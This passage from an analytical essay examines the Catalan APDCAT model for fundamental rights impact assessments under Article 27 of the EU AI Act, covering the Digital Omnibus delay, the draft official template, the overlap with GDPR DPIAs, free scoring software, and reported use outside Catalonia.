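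The Catalan teams explained most of their ratings in writing. But none describes using the scores to decide whether its project should go ahead, even though the cancer team expected a high residual impact on many patients' health. By contrast, one of the Dutch pilots ended with the termination of a fraud detection algorithm.

Consulting the public would be difficult within six to nine hours of meetings. Under the Dutch approach, organisations run any citizen panels or surveys separately and bring the results to the meetings. Catalan organisations could do the same. The university team could have used such a survey before it removed the students' dashboard to protect their mental health. Some students might well prefer to see a prediction about themselves that their tutors can already see.

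## The model, the law and its use since publication

### Matching Article 27 to the model

Article 27 of the AI Act lists six things that a FRIA must contain. Mantelero and colleagues assign points (a) to (c) to the planning phase, (d) to risk analysis, and (e) and (f) to risk management. The match is looser between the legal text, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, and the forms that assessors fill in:

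| Article 27(1) | What the model's forms cover | What the deployer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | The system's aims and main features | How the system fits into its own procedures |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | No question | Both |
| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | A question on both, including vulnerable people | Nothing |
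| (d) Specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information | A description and four ratings for each right | A check against the provider's information |
| (e) Human oversight | Only what assessors choose to list as a safeguard | A description that follows the provider's instructions for use |
| (f) Measures if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Measures to prevent or reduce harm | A plan for when harm occurs, and a way to complain |

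The gap at point (b) is easy to close. Mantelero and colleagues include the period and frequency of use in their account of the first phase, but none of the twenty questions covers them. The gap at point (f) matters more. The model concentrates on making harm less likely or less severe, whereas the Act also requires the deployer to set out what it will do once something has gone wrong. In the university case, giving only tutors full access may prevent stigma, but a student whom the platform wrongly marked as likely to leave also needs someone to complain to.

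In other respects the model goes beyond the law, since Article 27 doesn't require levels, matrices or a second scoring. A deployer could describe the "specific risks of harm" in words and still comply. Mantelero and colleagues regard points (d) and (f) as the legal basis for scoring. That is a reasonable reading of the Act's purpose, but the Catalan scale is only one way to meet the duty.

### Systems and organisations outside the duty

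The duty in Article 27 binds only certain deployers of high-risk systems, though APDCAT has sometimes wrongly described it as binding everyone who develops one. It covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. Products such as medical devices can also be high-risk under Article 6(1), but that classification alone does not bring them under Article 27.

At least two of the four trial projects were probably outside Article 27, although Mantelero and colleagues present all four as belonging to areas in Annex III. The university platform fits easily. The personnel system fits too, but its owner has no duty to carry out a FRIA unless the owner provides public services. The cancer system would more probably count as a medical device, since the health care entries in Annex III cover eligibility for services and the handling of emergencies, not the choice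 of treatment. The voice assistant for older people doesn't decide who is eligible for anything, so it may not be high-risk at all.

The projects were still sensible ones to assess. The model is meant for providers as well as deployers, and providers have reason to use it because the Act makes them consider fundamental rights when they show that a high-risk system meets its requirements. The Act also has a separate provision for the most powerful general-purpose models. A provider's assessment can save its customers work too, because Article 27(2) lets a deployer rely on one "in similar cases".

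Because the model ties every rating to a setting, it is especially hard to say how similar two cases must be for one to reuse the other's assessment. A hospital outside Europe could not safely reuse the ratings the cancer team made for European patients. It could reuse the description of the system and the list of rights, then estimate likelihood again for its own patients.

### The new deadline

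Deployers do not yet have to carry out Article 27 assessments. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. The legislators said they delayed the requirement because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

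For systems already on the market or in service by December 2027, the Act will apply to operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A town council that starts using AI to assess benefit claims in early 2027 could therefore wait more than three years before it had to carry out a FRIA.

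A bank with an old credit-scoring system has no such deadline and might never have to do an assessment if the design stays the same. The exemption applies to the type and model of the system, so later copies of the same design are exempt too. This is odd, because credit scoring is one of the few purely private uses that Article 27 specifically covers.

In a December 2025 report, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) urged member states, providers and deployers to start preparing for the high-risk rules whatever happened to the timetable. The agency had interviewed providers, deployers and AI experts in several countries, including Germany and Ireland, before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. It concluded that assessing fundamental rights is good practice and leads to better-performing technology. Interviews can show that developers believe assessments improve performance, but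 establishing that they do would require comparing systems with and without an assessment.

The delay means that assessments will remain voluntary for at least another year for organisations that use the Catalan model. This gives them time to try the method on systems they could still change or abandon. But without a legal requirement, busy organisations lack the most obvious reason to start.

### The official questionnaire

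Article 27 also requires the deployer to report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A narrow exception covers systems that an authority has allowed onto the market for exceptional reasons. The deployer doesn't have to wait for approval, but it must submit a completed questionnaire, using a template that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has to supply.

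The European Commission announced a draft of that template on 16 November 2026, in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and invited comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office developed the draft with input from the Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template's questions follow the order of Article 27(1), and a draft explanatory notice covers matters such as who must carry out an assessment and when. The AI Office also sought deployers to try the template on one of their own systems, with expressions of interest due by 4 December. It plans to put the final version online as an automated tool.

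Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Catalan forms can't replace it. The model could still help deployers work out their answers. For example, a university could score its platform's effect on each right, then use the reasons behind those scores to describe the risks in the official questionnaire.

It is less certain whether many deployers will do so, because they would then have to transfer the results to another form. The official template is meant to let deployers comply "in a simplified manner". An organisation with one overworked data protection officer may well complete only the compulsory questionnaire.

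### Two assessments of the same system

Many deployers will owe a DPIA as well. The two duties differ as follows:

| | FRIA under Article 27 of the AI Act | DPIA under Article 35 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First use of a system listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure | Processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk |
| Responsible party | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance | The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data |
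| Rights covered | All fundamental rights | People's rights and freedoms, in practice mainly privacy and data protection |
| Personal data | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Who hears of the result | The market surveillance authority | The data protection authority, if a high risk would remain |

A private employer that screens job applicants with AI would probably have to carry out a DPIA but not a FRIA. A public university that predicts which students will drop out would probably have to do both. The last row also matters for the Catalan model, which sets no limit on acceptable residual impact. Under the GDPR, a controller that can't reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. Article 27 of the AI Act has no equivalent step.

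The Omnibus changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* gives both the old and new wording. Previously, if a DPIA already met one of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA was to "complement" the DPIA. Under the new Article 27(4), the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The new Article 27(5) requires the AI Office's template to allow for this. The Catalan guide still quotes the old version of paragraph 4.

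The amendment spares deployers some repetition, but they still have to assess whatever the DPIA left out. They can usually reuse the DPIA's description of the data and of who handles them safely. But if its analysis of other rights is thin, copying it into the FRIA will repeat the fault.

### Enforcing rights through the GDPR

Mantelero and colleagues argue that a DPIA should cover rights beyond data protection, citing 2017 guidelines by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities. Under the guidelines, "rights and freedoms" refers primarily to privacy and data protection, but may also include other rights, such as freedom of speech and non-discrimination. This supports their view, though the word "primarily" may also help explain why so many organisations never assess the other rights.

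The authors proposed that data protection authorities could step in under Article 35 of the GDPR, and the postponement has made that proposal more useful than it was in January 2025. Article 35 already applies, while Article 27 of the AI Act will not apply until December 2027. After that, Article 35 will still cover private employers and older systems that the AI Act does not cover. If the DPIA for a recruitment tool does not mention discrimination, an authority could reasonably ask for a better one.

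The proposal's restriction to personal data is its least serious limit, because the GDPR defines the term broadly. A more serious one is that a data protection authority can enforce only the GDPR. It can demand a proper DPIA from the controller, but it can't use Article 35 to make a deployer complete the AI Office's questionnaire or notify the market surveillance authority.

APDCAT's limited jurisdiction is a further problem. As Rijo (2026) notes in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, it supervises the Catalan public sector and private entities that carry out public functions, so a commercial bank's credit scoring is normally a matter for the Spanish agency. Staff expertise is another difficulty. The team in the cancer case doubted whether data protection officers know enough about rights other than data protection, and the same doubt applies to the authorities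 that would check their work. FRA asked the EU and its member states to give oversight authorities enough money, staff and technical support to supervise AI effectively.

Under Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents produced under the Act from the market surveillance authority if they need them for their own work. That authority must provide the documents without undue delay, and ask the provider or deployer for them if necessary. Both sides must also cooperate with each other. APDCAT is one of the designated bodies, so it could obtain a university's completed questionnaire and compare it with the DPIA. It keeps any power it already has to request information directly.

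I think this is a more promising role than enforcing a substitute for the FRIA through the GDPR. If a DPIA rates a risk as low and the questionnaire describes the same risk as serious, the authority can ask about that specific discrepancy. But this role depends on deployers having submitted something, so Article 35 would remain the fallback for those that hadn't.

### A combined template and free software

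The network of Catalan data protection officers now offers a form that combines the two assessments. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* starts with a single description of the project, the personal data, the AI system and the organisations involved. It then has separate tests for whether the project needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA. This order is sensible because an organisation may be required to do only one of them.

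The DPIA part covers the necessity and proportionality of the processing, the lawfulness of using data to train AI, and the opinions of the people concerned. The original twenty questions did not cover necessity, so this is a partial improvement. An organisation can still show that it needs to process certain data without considering whether it needs AI to do it. The template is 64 pages long, which is hard to reconcile with the authors' objection to long checklists, although a document that covers two legal duties was bound to be longer.

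On 7 October 2026, APDCAT released free software for the model. According to Rijo, the program runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, in Catalan, Spanish or English. The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, enters four ratings for each, and lists the safeguards. The program then recalculates the residual risk and exports a report in PDF or Word. The program includes an example for organisations to adapt to their own system.

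In the published trials, different teams got different results from the same pair of ratings. Software could fix this by always applying the same matrix. Assessors would still have to decide which population to count as exposed, and whether harm is "significant" or "serious". APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

The program works entirely on the user's computer and makes no remote connections. This suits organisations with confidential projects, but it also means that APDCAT can't learn from the program how many assessments people have completed or what they found. The program's report isn't the official questionnaire, which the AI Office published in draft almost six weeks later.

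### Use outside Catalonia

At a congress in 2025, Joana Marí of APDCAT, which promotes the model, said that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were already using it as a reference. Rijo repeats the claim from an APDCAT press release. Using the model "as a reference" could mean anything from reading it to scoring a real system with it.

The evidence is most concrete for Croatia, whose data protection authority has published the whole guide in Croatian, including the four cases. The translation uses one word for both "probability" and "likelihood", so two columns in the main scoring table have the same heading. It also translates the harm to a right with a word that means prejudice or bias, so a Croatian assessor could easily conclude that the gravity rating is only about discrimination. Anyone who had worked through a case with these forms would probably have noticed these errors.

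There has also been a workshop in Croatia and an agreement with the Basque Country, and Malta is among the places reported to have adopted the model. This shows interest from other authorities, but documented use would require an organisation to name its system, explain its ratings and say what it changed as a result. The four Catalan cases do this to varying degrees, and one company is left unnamed. The claims about other places don't include a comparable case.

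The guide's licence may discourage some adaptations. Mantelero and colleagues hope to inspire organisations in Europe and beyond that lack a tested model. But APDCAT published the text under a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use and the distribution of modified versions. A hospital can fill in the forms for its own purposes, though a health ministry would need APDCAT's permission to publish a version with extra questions for hospitals.

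Mantelero, the method's author, has also brought it to researchers with EU funding. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a May 2026 note for the European Commission's research department, advises applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and similar schemes. It shows how to combine a FRIA with a project's ethics assessment. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights.

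These are the main principles of the Catalan model, and many research teams that have never heard of APDCAT may now encounter them when they apply for funding. However, the note states that it is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations, and following it does not guarantee that a team will pass the Commission's ethics review.
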